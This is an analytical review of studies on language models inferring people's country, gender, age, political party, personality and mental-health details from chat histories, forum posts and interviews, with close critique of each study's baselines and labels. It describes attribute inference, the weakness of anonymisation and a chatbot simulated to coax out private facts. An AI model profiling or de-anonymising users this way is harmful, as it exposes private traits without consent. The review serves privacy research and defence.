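Demographics are a fairer test of zero-shot inference from chats, because the sample is large and the labels contain little error. Zaman and Garimella tested what a model could infer from chats that someone had tried to anonymize. They first had Llama-3.3-70B remove every message in which users described their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity (for example, "as a single mother"). The same model then read each of the 1,057 remaining histories and guessed the person's country, gender and age bracket, writing two or three sentences of reasoning before each answer.

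They compared the guesses with two baselines. One always named the commonest class. The other, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees, and the researchers trained it on word frequencies, writing style, topics and sentiment from the same chats. All the scores are weighted F1 except in the last column:

| | Commonest class | Trained XGBoost | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
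| Country | .26 | .52 | .86 | 81% |
| Gender | .52 | .64 | .76 | 76% |
| Age bracket | .23 | .48 | .51 | 52% |

The chats still contained obvious clues to country, so the very strong result is less impressive than it looks. The filter left messages in their original language, which was Portuguese for most Brazilians, and could also leave in local slang and currencies. Labelling everyone who wrote in Portuguese as Brazilian and everyone else as Indian would score about .49 if all the Brazilians used Portuguese. XGBoost scored only slightly higher, which suggests that it was a weak baseline here.

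Llama still did far better than that simple rule, and its task was harder than the baselines' because it could name any country, while XGBoost had only four to choose from. This also explains why Llama's F1 is higher than its accuracy. If it wrongly places a Nigerian in the United States, which isn't one of the four countries, its recall for Nigeria falls but its precision for the four doesn't.

For gender, the model was right 76% of the time, compared with 66% for always answering "male". The Facebook model reached 92% against a similar baseline, but it was trained on posts from tens of thousands of people, and Facebook users had more reason to write about their social lives.

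For age, Llama scored only .03 higher than XGBoost. Llama chose the right bracket 52% of the time, a modest improvement on the 40% it would have achieved by always choosing 25–34. This is a poor result for an attribute that can be predicted so well from Facebook posts. The scoring makes it look worse, though, because mistaking a 34-year-old for a 36-year-old counts as a miss.

A stronger model would probably do better. Before the main study, Zaman and Garimella tried four open models on 100 cases per attribute, and accuracy rose with model size every time. For age, it rose from 38% with the smallest model to 51% with Llama-3.3-70B. They tested no proprietary models and used a compressed version of Llama.

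The guesser saw only messages that the filter had passed, and the same model did both jobs so that the guesser would have no advantage. It still had one, because it could combine hundreds of messages that the filter had checked one at a time. A question about a cricket score, a price in rupees and a complaint about a bus route might each be harmless, but together they greatly narrow down who the user could be. Deleting sensitive messages therefore isn't enough to make a chat history anonymous.

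The risk is greatest for data that leaves the company, such as research collections or logs handed over in a lawsuit. OpenAI can already estimate a user's country from their internet address, but someone who downloads a supposedly anonymous data set can infer it only from the text.

### How much history the model needed

To find out how quickly the clues accumulate, Zaman and Garimella ran each prompt twenty times per person, first with the earliest 5% of the history, then with 10%, and so on up to all of it. This is how often the guesses were correct:

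| Share of history | Country | Gender | Age bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59% | 73% | 43% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 49% |
| 50% | 78% | 76% | 52% |
| 100% | 81% | 76% | 52% |

For someone with 427 messages, 5% is about 21 messages. That was nearly enough for gender, which hardly improved afterwards. Country improved much more.

Zaman and Garimella measured the smallest share of a person's history at which the model's guess became correct and stayed correct. The median was 5%, the smallest share they tested, for country and gender, and 70% for age. These figures cover only people for whom the model's final guess was correct, and they overstate how quickly a model with a default answer infers a trait. If it calls everyone male until it sees evidence otherwise, it "identifies" most men immediately without having learned anything about them. The median for women was higher, at 20%.

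A drop in accuracy at one step may also explain much of the 70% figure for age. Accuracy was 52% with the first 60% of the history, 43% with 65%, and 53% with 70%. At the 65% step, the model must have been wrong about at least 97 of the 550 people whose age bracket it eventually got right, so the smallest share that could count for them was 70%. The table shows the benefit of more history better, and for age most of that benefit came in the first quarter or half.

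More text could also lower accuracy. For Brazilians, it fell from 94% with a quarter of the history to 81% with all of it, perhaps because some of them later wrote more in English, which made the best clue less visible.

### Who the model got wrong

The errors were far from evenly spread:

| Group | People | Guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
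| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
| Aged 45 and over | 59 | 0% |
| India | 456 | 95% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% |

The model classified 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. Recall for women rose only from 46% with a quarter of the history to 50% with all of it. When the model answered "female", it was right 76% of the time, so it had some evidence to go on, but it required much more evidence to answer "female" than to answer "male".

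Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four recurring stereotypes. The model treated questions about programming, Linux or finance as signs of a man. It treated advanced technical skill as a sign of a Western country, and fluent English without local expressions as a sign of the United States. It treated interest in modern software as a sign of youth, so it put people over 45 who discussed 3D modelling into younger age brackets.

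A model's stated reasons aren't necessarily what produced its answer, but here they match the errors well. The wording of the prompts may also have caused the errors, because each prompt included a sample answer, which was "Male" for gender, "18-24" for age and Germany for country. But the model guessed Germany for only one person, so the samples probably had little influence.

Any guesser with weak evidence would make some of these errors. Only 6% of the donors were 45 or over, so someone trying to maximise accuracy would rarely choose that bracket. If most people who ask about Linux are men, "male" is the best guess for anyone who asks about it, even though it will be wrong for every woman who does. But the model didn't know the make-up of the sample, and a guesser that misses all 59 older people can't be used to find them, even if its average score is high.

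The errors about countries also come partly from default guesses. The model named the United States or the United Kingdom for 113 people, none of whom lived in either country. Zaman and Garimella write in their discussion that it mistook about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis for Americans or Britons. This is an overstatement, because those two groups account for 140 wrong guesses, more than the 113 people the model placed in those countries. India's precision of .88 implies that the model also placed about 59 people in India who lived elsewhere, and many of them may have been Pakistanis.

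So the same technique exposes some people and misclassifies others. A young Indian man who asks ChatGPT about code is easy to identify from an anonymised history, but a Pakistani woman who asks the same questions in fluent English may appear in an advertiser's records as an American man.

### The same people's searches and videos

Comparisons between chats and older digital footprints usually involve different people, models and scoring methods. It is hard to say, for example, whether ChatGPT histories reveal more than Facebook likes, because nobody has collected both from the same group. Zaman and Garimella avoided this problem for Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. They asked 212 of the Indian donors for these records as well, and had Llama guess from each with nearly identical prompts.

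These are the weighted F1 scores. The last column is the score for always naming the commonest class, calculated from the numbers of people in each group:

| | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches | YouTube viewing | Commonest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | .54 | .44 | .49 | .39 | .22 |
| Gender | .88 | .90 | .89 | .86 | .74 |
| Religion | .71 | .75 | .83 | .72 | unknown |
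| Education | .78 | .73 | .68 | .67 | unknown |
| Monthly income | .56 | .62 | .55 | .51 | unknown |
| Vote in 2024 | .52 | .46 | .43 | .29 | unknown |

ChatGPT histories were the best source for age, education and voting, and one of the two kinds of search history was best for gender, religion and income. Viewing histories were usually the worst. People choose the words of a search, but a video may play automatically, or someone else in the household may be watching.

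Many of the gaps between sources are small. For gender, the model identified 23 of the 38 women from Google searches and 20 from chats, so a difference of three people explains most of ChatGPT's lower score. The gender scores are high largely because 82% of the group was male. ChatGPT's advantage for age is more convincing, since the model got about 117 people right from chats and 95 from Google searches. It correctly identified none of the 18 people aged 45 or over from any of the four sources.

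Religion could be inferred from YouTube searches because people looked up prayers, rituals and scriptures. The score of .71 for religion from ChatGPT histories may tell us almost nothing. About 80% of Indians are Hindu, and if the same was true of these donors, always answering "Hindu" would also have scored .71. The education score has the same problem, because people who do online tasks in English may well be mostly graduates.

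Predictions from the chats might have been more accurate without the filter, which removed messages in which people stated their age, gender or religion. A company running a chatbot would still have those messages.

The voting result is the hardest to interpret. The model chose between the ruling party, the main opposition and any other party, and its score of .52 from chats was the best of the four. But if 60% of the donors had voted for the ruling party, always guessing that party would have scored .45.

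## Political alignment and demographics from public posts

Anyone can collect public forum posts, while chat histories stay private unless someone shares or leaks them. Forums also allow a cleaner test of political inference than the Indian chat logs did, because researchers can pick two groups of equal size, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### Guessing a party from one text

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used two American sources. The first was Debate.org, a website where pairs of users argue for and against a proposition. On their profiles, 1,776 debaters listed their party as Republican and 1,735 as Democratic. These 3,511 people had written 22,265 arguments in 23 categories, including politics, religion and music.

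The second source was Reddit, which is divided into thousands of communities called subreddits, where members vote comments up or down. Reddit users don't declare a party, so Lee and colleagues inferred it from these votes. They sampled 1,000 people whose comments in r/Conservative had a positive average score and labelled them Republicans, then used the same method in r/democrats to label Democrats. They collected up to 100 recent comments from each person, removed any from those two subreddits, and combined each person's comments in each remaining subreddit into one text. This left 1,992 people and 45,960 texts.

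To check the Reddit labels, five of the researchers read 50 comments from the two subreddits and guessed each writer's party. The majority guess matched the label 92% of the time. So the comments do sound partisan, but nobody confirmed the labels by asking the writers how they vote.

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, then read one text at a time and had to answer "Republican" or "Democratic" for each, with a confidence rating from 1 to 5. On single nonpolitical texts, GPT-4o's macro F1 was .619 for Debate.org and .606 for Reddit. With two groups of equal size, that means it was right about six times in ten.

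GPT-4o's confidence ratings helped indicate when its guesses were right. Across all texts, it scored around .5, or chance, at its lowest confidence and above .8 at its highest. Most of the Reddit ratings were at the low end. A typical text therefore contains almost no evidence of the writer's party, though a few contain a lot.

### Three ways of combining the guesses

Lee and colleagues tried three ways of turning many guesses into one answer per person. Here is an invented Reddit user with four texts:

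| Text | Guess | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | Republican | 1 |
| Baseball | Republican | 1 |
| Films | Republican | 2 |
| Health insurance | Democratic | 5 |

A majority vote ignores confidence, so the answer is Republican, by three to one. The confidence-weighted average weights each guess by its rating. The Republican guesses have 4 of the 9 points, or .44, which is less than half, so the answer is Democratic. The maximum-confidence method takes a vote among only the texts with the highest rating. Here that is just the text about health insurance, so the answer is again Democratic.

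The last two methods can also disagree. If all three Republican guesses had a confidence of 2, they would have 6 of 11 points and win the weighted average, but the maximum-confidence method would still yield Democratic.

These are GPT-4o's macro F1 scores:

| | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One non-political text | .619 | .606 |
| All non-political texts, confidence-weighted | .682 | .772 |
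| All non-political texts, maximum confidence | .685 | .799 |
| All political texts, maximum confidence | .750 | .829 |

Combining texts helped much more on Reddit than on Debate.org, probably because the method had more texts per user to choose from. The average Reddit user had 21 non-political texts, of which the maximum-confidence method used 2.4. The average Debate.org user had 5.4, of which it used 1.6. If 8% of texts revealed the writer's party, someone with 5 texts would have a 34% chance of having written at least one that did, and someone with 21 would have an 83% chance.

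### How non-political the texts were

If the answer depends on two or three texts per person, the topics of those texts matter. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o sort subreddits by their descriptions into the 23 Debate.org headings, and counted everything outside "Politics" as general. The general category therefore included r/MarchAgainstNazis (sorted under society), r/Anarcho_Capitalism (philosophy) and r/climateskeptics (science). The sample also dates from September 2024, less than two months before a US presidential election, when people were probably arguing about politics in many kinds of subreddits.

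The researchers therefore trained a classifier to recognise political texts and removed the texts it flagged from the general ones. In this test, which covered half the users, GPT-4o scored .722 on Reddit and .670 on Debate.org. The classifier did not recognise political texts very well on Reddit (its macro F1 was .673), so some probably remained. The .799 is best read as the score for people who sometimes talk about politics outside political forums. The score would presumably be lower than .722 for people who never do.

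Llama reached .745 on the same filtered Reddit texts, so this kind of inference doesn't require a large or expensive model.

Some subjects were much more revealing than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored .742 from arguments about religion, almost as high as from politics, followed by .698 for science and .687 for health. Sports, music, fashion and films were among the least revealing. The ranking was similar for both models and on both sites. Subjects tended to be more revealing when their texts resembled political ones or when the same people also debated politics.

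Within a subject, GPT-4o's confidence depended on particular words. It was low for texts with words like "penny", "foods" or "car", and high for texts that mentioned taxes, abortion, Tesla or Taylor Swift. Democrats used some of these words, such as "Taylor Swift", more often. But both parties used "abortion" about equally, so you can't tell a writer's party from that word alone. To classify such texts correctly, a model has to use what the writer says about abortion, which is hard for a model that only counts words.

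### How trained models compared

Lee and colleagues also trained several standard classifiers on the same data. On single non-political texts from Debate.org, the best of them scored .612, not significantly different from GPT-4o's .619. On Reddit, the best scored .579 and GPT-4o scored .606.

GPT-4o's lead grew when each person's guesses were combined, partly because the comparison used confidence ratings only for GPT-4o. With a plain majority vote, it scored .632 per person on Debate.org and .642 on Reddit, compared with .599 and .619 for the best trained models. Using confidence ratings raised its scores to .650 and .693. (These are lower than its main results, apparently because each round of this test used only a fifth of the texts.) Lee and colleagues used only the majority vote for the trained models because, they say, those models don't produce confidence scores. But logistic regression,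 one of the methods they used, does produce a probability, which could have served the same purpose.

GPT-4o also outperformed the best trained model when the researchers kept at most ten arguments per debater. The trained model's score on single texts fell from .612 to .577, while GPT-4o's rose slightly to .628. The trained model had probably learned to recognise some of the most prolific debaters, whose arguments could appear in both the training data and the test.

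GPT-4o is therefore somewhat better than a simple classifier trained on a few thousand people. The comparison doesn't show that it would beat a modern model trained on many more.

### Why committed partisans are easier

The main weakness of this evidence is how people were selected. Everyone in the Reddit sample had taken part in a party's own forum and won approval there. The Debate.org users had chosen to display their party, and only about 8% of the site's debaters displayed one of the two main parties. Such people probably bring up politics more often than most and hold more consistent views. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not generalise to broader populations.

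GPT-4o was about as accurate for users with low comment scores in the party forum as for those with high ones. This suggests that the study's choice of cutoff had little effect on accuracy, but all of these users were still active in a partisan forum.

Testing a model only on Democrats and Republicans also changes the task. In a group of 100 people, 30 might be Democrats, 30 Republicans and 40 neither. A model that must name a party for each person and is right about 80% of the partisans gets 48 people right. It also assigns a party to the 40 people who don't have one, and an advertiser who buys the resulting list can't tell which people those are.

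Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) tested a less partisan group in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*. They used 1,384 X accounts whose owners had reported their age, gender, social class and politics in a 2018 survey. The researchers gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, only each account's username and let them search the web. Accuracy was lowest for politics, where o3 picked the right one of three options less than half the time.

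GPT-4o did better than that, but always answering "moderate" might well have beaten both models. The survey had five political categories, and Alizadeh and colleagues merged the middle three into "moderate", leaving only strong liberals and strong conservatives outside it. Age has the same problem, since one of the four age bands ran from 25 to 64 and the median age in the original survey was 33.

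These results are also only a rough guide to what posts reveal, because the models may not have read many of them. In a smaller test with invented accounts, the models gave answers even for suspended accounts, where only a name and a picture were visible.

### The 85.5% from 2023

Much of the current work on demographics builds on *Beyond Memorization*, in which Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested nine language models on 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. The models had three guesses at each of eight attributes. Researchers still use versions of the study's prompt. The version in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) has the model play an expert investigator in a guessing game and reason step by step before answering.

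GPT-4, the best of the nine models, was right with its first guess 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. These figures measure agreement with labels that Staab and colleagues made by reading the Reddit users' profiles, without asking the users anything. The researchers wrote down whatever they could work out about each person and rated their certainty from 1 to 5. They could use search engines for the harder cases and see which subreddit each comment came from. The test included only labels with a certainty of at least 3.

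The middle column gives the number of profiles that had such a label:

| | Profiles with a label, out of 520 | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Income | 40 | 62.5% |

Eight attributes for each of 520 people make 4,160 facts to infer. The researchers were confident about 1,066 of them (26%), and GPT-4's guesses matched theirs on about 911 (22% of the total). GPT-4 may have guessed some of the others correctly too, but there were no labels to check them against. The 85.5% is therefore GPT-4's accuracy on the facts that a careful reader could also infer. Its chance of correctly guessing an attribute of a random Reddit user must be lower, unless it did as well on people whose posts contained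 few clues a careful reader could use.

The labels could also hide errors. If a human labeler and GPT-4 both guess that someone who posts about engines is a man, the guess counts as correct even if the writer is a woman. In the donated ChatGPT histories, where people had reported their own gender, Llama-3.3-70B identified gender correctly only 76% of the time. The models and texts were different, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the source of the labels matters.

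Good labels are hard to get in this field. *SPARC* (2026) describes the main options. Staab and colleagues kept their data private because it was sensitive. RedDust labels more than 300,000 Reddit users by searching for set patterns in which people state a fact about themselves, so it covers only people who do. SynthPAI contains 7,800 comments written by language models playing invented characters. The characters' attributes are known exactly, but a character built from a list of attributes may drop more hints than a real person does.

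In the 2023 study, GPT-4 nearly matched human investigators who had more information, and Staab and colleagues estimate that it did so at a hundredth of the cost. This still matters because reading through everyone's posts used to be too expensive, even though a stalker could always read through one person's.

### Removing names and places from posts

In one of the study's examples, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer was in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. Software that deletes place names would not change the comment, because it doesn't name a city.

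To measure how much anonymisation software helps, Staab and colleagues ran all the comments through a commercial tool from Microsoft. It replaced places, addresses, people, organisations, events, dates, ages, numbers and sums of money with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, which is still very good given that the model could name any place in the world.

The tool lowered accuracy most on facts that people had stated openly. Accuracy fell from 85% to 44% for the easiest labels, from 78% to 64% for those of medium difficulty, and from 69% to 62% for the hardest. The percentages for the hardest labels imply that there were only 13 of them, so that drop represents a single guess.

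Staab and colleagues also tried a chatbot that secretly sought private facts. For ethical reasons they simulated the users too. GPT-4 played both sides, and the simulated users were instructed not to reveal anything private. The chatbot's first guesses at location, age and sex were right 59.2% of the time overall, and 67.9% of the time for sex alone, where random guessing would score 50%. Peters and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that elicitation works because it used real people.

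### Labels from the users themselves

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of the problems with labels by using real Reddit histories from people who had shown their age or sex in their "flair", a short tag beside a username. The labels therefore came from the users, not from someone reading their comments. The researchers discarded comments that stated either fact directly, which left 208 people and 93,591 comments.

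With a direct prompt based on Staab and colleagues' method, GPT-4o was right 92.1% of the time, averaged over age and sex, although seven histories were too long for it to process. This is stronger evidence than the 85.5%, but it covers only two attributes, and age was scored generously, since a guess counted as correct if it was close to the true age or gave a suitable range that contained it. People who display their age and sex on a forum may also be unusually open in what they write.

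Khan and colleagues' own system, GraphProfiler, was less accurate, at 84.6%. On the synthetic SynthPAI comments, where it guessed all eight attributes, it scored 86.7%, again slightly below the direct prompt. Khan and colleagues designed it to show which posts an inference came from. It turns each post into linked facts, such as "has a part-time job" or "worries about rent", joins these into a network for each person, and answers questions from the network while keeping track of the original posts.

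For a typical guess, GPT-4o cited about 3% of a person's posts, or about a dozen for someone with 450 comments, the average in this sample. It guessed correctly 51.9% of the time from the cited posts alone, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. Random guesses about sex would be right about half the time, so the model must usually have declined to guess when it saw random posts.

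Deleting the posts that the system cited gave people only limited protection. Khan and colleagues took 30 people whose attributes the system had guessed correctly, deleted the cited posts and ran it again. It was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 88.3% when they deleted the same number of random posts. Losing a few random posts shouldn't hide much, so some of both drops probably comes from rebuilding the network and asking again. Choosing the cited posts over random ones therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Long posting histories contain redundant clues, so the model can use others when the most obvious ones are gone.

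### Conversations about mental health

A conversation about someone's troubles is much shorter than a Reddit history but far more personal. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a person's profile a model could recover from one such conversation. They took 240 real profiles from a national American health survey, each with 21 attributes, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person in a conversation with GPT-5.4 as the chatbot. They told Claude to treat personal information as private and not volunteer it. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript without seeing the profile and guessed the attributes.

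The reported accuracy of 76.5% counts only the attributes that the model tried to guess, which were 43% of the total. Its first guesses recovered 33% of the average profile. The difference between accuracy and recovery is clearest for sex, which the model got right every time it guessed but guessed in only 61 of the 240 conversations. For age, it was right 87% of the time when it guessed, but recovered only 41% of all the ages.

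Wang, Keedy and colleagues also report that 239 of the 240 conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health. This figure means little, because the model could make three guesses at each attribute, and one attribute was a distress score with only three levels, so it would always be right if it named all three. Its first guess at the distress level was right in 62% of the conversations, better than the one third expected from random guessing.

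The researchers compared the simulated chats with transcripts of real counselling sessions. GPT-5.4 found evidence for about nine attributes per conversation in both, but the attributes differed. It guessed at the person's sex in 86% of the real sessions and 25% of the simulated ones, and at the severity of their depression in 27% of the real sessions and 86% of the simulated ones. A language model playing a distressed person apparently talks about symptoms, while real people mention their husbands, children and jobs. The study therefore probably overstates how much one chat reveals about mental health and understates how much it reveals about demographics.

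### Whether people see it coming

People can only guard against such inferences if they can anticipate them. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether 240 Americans could anticipate them. Participants read short comments from SynthPAI and rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight attributes. According to the data set, each comment revealed exactly one of the eight.

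On average, participants rated the right attribute as "likely" or "very likely" 48% of the time. Choosing at random among the five possible answers would give 40%. They were best at location and relationship status, which they recognised more than 60% of the time, and worst at occupation, at 21%. One writer commented that they got more respect for driving people around after turning 30, and a model had inferred from this that the writer was a taxi driver.

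A second score also gave credit for correctly ruling out the other seven attributes. Participants averaged .58, which the researchers compare with .40 for random answers. But answering "unlikely" to everything would score .50, only slightly below the participants' average.

Participants then learned which attribute the comment revealed and tried to rewrite it so that a model could no longer infer it. They succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT given the same information. Most people paraphrased, which seldom helped because the new wording usually still contained the clue. Replacing a detail with something more general worked better, such as changing "MBA" to "my degree" to hide the writer's level of education. However, the participants were editing a stranger's comment for a small payment, and might try harder to protect their own private information.

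Monteiro and colleagues also found that people were less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they hadn't expected them. They showed 18 people what a model had inferred from their own ChatGPT histories, and the participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. On a scale from 1 to 5, comfort averaged 3.17 for intrusive inferences that participants had expected and 1.74 for those that surprised them. One participant was startled that the system had inferred she might be socially isolated, and it bothered her because she hadn't thought it could tell from her earlier chats.

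Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the company running the chatbot, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside apps that would act on the information. These 18 people had all agreed to let a research tool analyse their chat histories, so the general public may well be less comfortable with all three.

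## Whether the scores reflect a stable trait

A score for conscientiousness is harder to check than a guess that someone lives in Melbourne, and researchers who call such a score "reliable" can mean different things. Suppose a program rated extraversion by counting exclamation marks. Its scores would be perfectly repeatable, because the same text would always get the same score. They would also be fairly stable, because people who use a lot of exclamation marks this year will probably use a lot next year. But they would have little validity, meaning that they would hardly measure extraversion.

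### Repeatable, stable and valid

Marengo and colleagues tested all three properties on the same 1,214 Italian Facebook users. These are GPT-4o's results:

| | Same posts, separate runs | Posts from two consecutive years | Agreement with self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .85 | .58 | .20 |
| Conscientiousness | .70 | .37 | .17 |
| Extraversion | .84 | .57 | .22 |
| Agreeableness | .89 | .45 | .12 |
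| Neuroticism | .77 | .48 | .14 |
| Average | .81 | .49 | .17 |

The first column compares single runs using intraclass correlations, which are like ordinary correlations but are also reduced when one run's scores are consistently higher than another's. The other two columns use averages of ten runs.

Agreeableness scores were the most repeatable and the least valid. Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores were more repeatable than GPT-4o's on every trait, at .90 or above, but their agreement with self-reports was slightly lower, averaging .15. The interview scores that Zhu and colleagues collected were also highly repeatable but almost unrelated to people's own answers.

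Stability over time is a harder test because the model has to find the same thing in different text. It still doesn't establish what that thing is. If GPT-4o's extraversion scores for the two years agreed only because both reflected extraversion, each year's scores would correlate with the trait at √.57 = .75. The questionnaire's extraversion scale had an internal consistency of .70, so the expected correlation with self-reports would be

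√(.57 × .70) = .63

The actual correlations were .18 and .21. By this estimate, self-reported extraversion accounts for only about a tenth of the stable part of the scores. The rest could reflect anything persistent about how someone uses Facebook, such as sharing football results. The prompt also included the number of likes each post received, so a model could rate people as more extraverted simply because they have many online friends.

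Park and colleagues tested whether their trained model's scores were stable by splitting people's posts into four six-month periods and scoring each period separately. Depending on which two periods were compared, between 331 and 1,424 people had written enough to be included. They concluded that the scores were stable over six-month intervals. No published study appears to have run this test on people's ordinary chatbot conversations.

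### One person, three posts

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) report a much more pessimistic result in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*. They took three Reddit posts from each of 1,667 people who had written in at least three communities, and scored every post on 26 dimensions, including the Big Five, values and attitudes to risk. Only 26 to 28% of the variance in scores was between people. Harry and colleagues attribute the other 72 to 74% to the person's state, and conclude that context shapes what people express two to three times as much as lasting differences do.

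However, that larger share also includes measurement error, probably a lot of it. Harry and colleagues scored each post in two ways. One method extracted features with word lists, and the other used GPT-4o to extract psychological patterns. GPT-4o then answered questionnaire items from each set of features. If the scores mostly reflected the writer's state and traits, the two methods should have agreed, but their scores for the same dimension correlated at only .06 on average.

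Harry and colleagues reply that the two methods produced similar profiles, with an average correlation of .71 across the 26 dimensions of a post. But the formula they give uses raw scores, and the questionnaires had different scales, some from 1 to 5 and others from -1 to 7. The correlation could therefore be high just because some dimensions have higher numbers than others, even if the two methods gave unrelated results about the writer. A similar problem inflated the correlation for the agents built from two-hour interviews.

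The study is good evidence that one post is a poor basis for a personality score, but weak evidence about how much personality varies with context. Even if only 27% of the variance in single-post scores were stable, averaging scores across posts would make them much more reliable. The average from 20 posts would correlate at .88 with the average from another 20 by the same person.

### When all the scores move together

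A test of five traits should produce five different pieces of information. Psychologists call this discriminant validity: scores for different traits shouldn't rise and fall together more than the traits themselves do. Agreement with self-reports can look good without it. Park and colleagues found that people's questionnaire scores for different traits correlated at .19 on average, ignoring signs. Suppose neuroticism is reversed so that all these correlations are positive, and a guesser knows only each person's average across the five traits. If it gives that one number as the score for every trait, its correlation with each self-report will be

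√((1 + 4 × .19) / 5) = .59

This beats every trained or zero-shot average in this field, yet the guesser can't tell a tidy introvert from a messy extravert.

*How well can an AI chatbot infer personality?* (Fan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports the most thorough test of discriminant validity in a chatbot interview. In the study, 1,444 American undergraduates completed a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and talked to a chatbot for 20 to 30 minutes. A trained model then estimated their traits from what they had typed.

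In the test sample, the model's scores correlated with self-reports of the same trait at .48 on average, slightly better than the .44 that GPT-4 reached when it secretly assessed people. However, Fan and colleagues had the advantages of a very long questionnaire and training data from similar students. The model's scores for different traits correlated with one another at .35, and Fan and colleagues call their discriminant validity "relatively poor". A student rated one standard deviation above average on conscientiousness would typically also be rated about a third of a standard deviation away from average on each other trait. An employer using such scores to find organised people would partly be selecting for whatever else correlates with the model's conscientiousness scores.

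The scores contained some separate information, since a guesser with only one number per person would have had an overlap of 1. They also had a factor structure comparable to the questionnaire's, meaning they grouped into traits in much the same way.

Fan and colleagues found the scores' reliability acceptable overall, both within one conversation and on retesting. But only 61 students supplied retest data, so a retest correlation of .70 would have a 95% confidence interval from .54 to .81. Students who answer the same interviewer's questions twice may also repeat the same stories, which makes this an easier test of stability than scoring unrelated texts from different months. *Understanding ourselves through AI* (Lubag, 2024) reports that most of the students were young women and that the chatbot's default questions were not designed to probe personality.

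Other chatbot interviews had the same weakness. *Beyond Scales and Essays*, a study of 189 people, reports that chatbot scores agreed well with questionnaire scores but distinguished less well between traits. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues had a chatbot ask 130 students and 88 working adults how they had behaved in particular situations at work. Zero-shot scores from a language model performed about as well as human ratings of the same interviews. But the scoring method seemed to affect the results more than the trait did, so the overlap between trait scores isn't limited to models trained to score personality.

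One likely cause is that some interviews contain little evidence. Sylvara and colleagues found that people wrote far less to the chatbot than others had said to human interviewers. If someone gives three short, cheerful answers, a model may have to base all five trait scores on a general good impression.

### Scores that lean one way

Models also make errors in a consistent direction. In *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?* (2024), Derner, Kučera and colleagues had 155 Czech participants write four letters of about 200 words each: a job application, a letter from a holiday, a complaint and an apology. GPT-4 rated the writers low, medium or high on each trait. As Di Cursi and colleagues describe the results, GPT-4 often answered "high" and rarely "low", and it did worse than the writers' partners and two outside raters. Derner and colleagues call the tendency toward high ratings a positivity bias.

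The letters themselves may have caused some of the overrating. People try to seem conscientious in a job application and considerate in an apology, so a model that doesn't adjust for this will rate nearly everyone highly. On the Italian Facebook posts, GPT-4o and Gemini instead rated people as less agreeable and conscientious than those people rated themselves, so no standard correction would work for every kind of text.

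The prompt can also bias a model toward one answer. Di Cursi and colleagues ran 135 experiments, each combining a model, a trait, a set of texts and a prompt, in which the model labeled the trait as present or absent. Only 13 reached an F1 score of .5 both for writers who had the trait and for writers who didn't. A coin toss would score about the same on the essays, where the two groups were almost equal in size. The best of the 13 scored about .6 for both groups, using Mistral, a small open model, to classify agreeableness from Facebook posts.

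As with GPT-3's one-sided answers, the models may still have ranked people better than these scores suggest. The wording of the prompts probably made the answers more one-sided. Di Cursi and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer 1 for "high or moderate levels" of a trait, but the essay labels split people near the middle, so about half of the moderate writers were labelled as lacking it. Their longer prompt for the other models, which produced more 1s, described in detail the behaviour that should lead to a 1 but gave only a list of adjectives for a 0.

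### Confidence that doesn't track accuracy

A biased score would be less harmful if the model's confidence ratings showed which scores were unreliable. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani tested whether they do by asking GPT-4o to rate its confidence in every score from 0 to 1. On the student essays, GPT-4o gave higher confidence ratings to higher scores, but the scores it rated as more certain were, if anything, further from the writers' own scores.

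The researchers then gave GPT-4o fewer and fewer tweets from each of 294 people, most of whom had supplied 100. As the number of tweets fell, the correlations with self-reports dropped towards zero for every trait. GPT-4o's confidence also fell, but it stayed fairly high even when the scores were useless. So anyone who keeps only the confident scores may be selecting the highest scores rather than the most accurate.

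When GPT-4o guessed people's political party, its more confident guesses were more likely to be right. Party may differ from traits like agreeableness because some posts come close to stating a party, and a model can recognise those posts. Few posts make it clear how agreeable someone is, so a model has little basis for confidence.

### Guessing the group's average

A model's personality scores might reflect only the writer's demographic group. For example, the model might infer that the writer is a young woman and return its estimate of the average personality of young women. These scores would be repeatable and stable, and would correlate somewhat with self-reports, but they would not measure how she differs from other young women.

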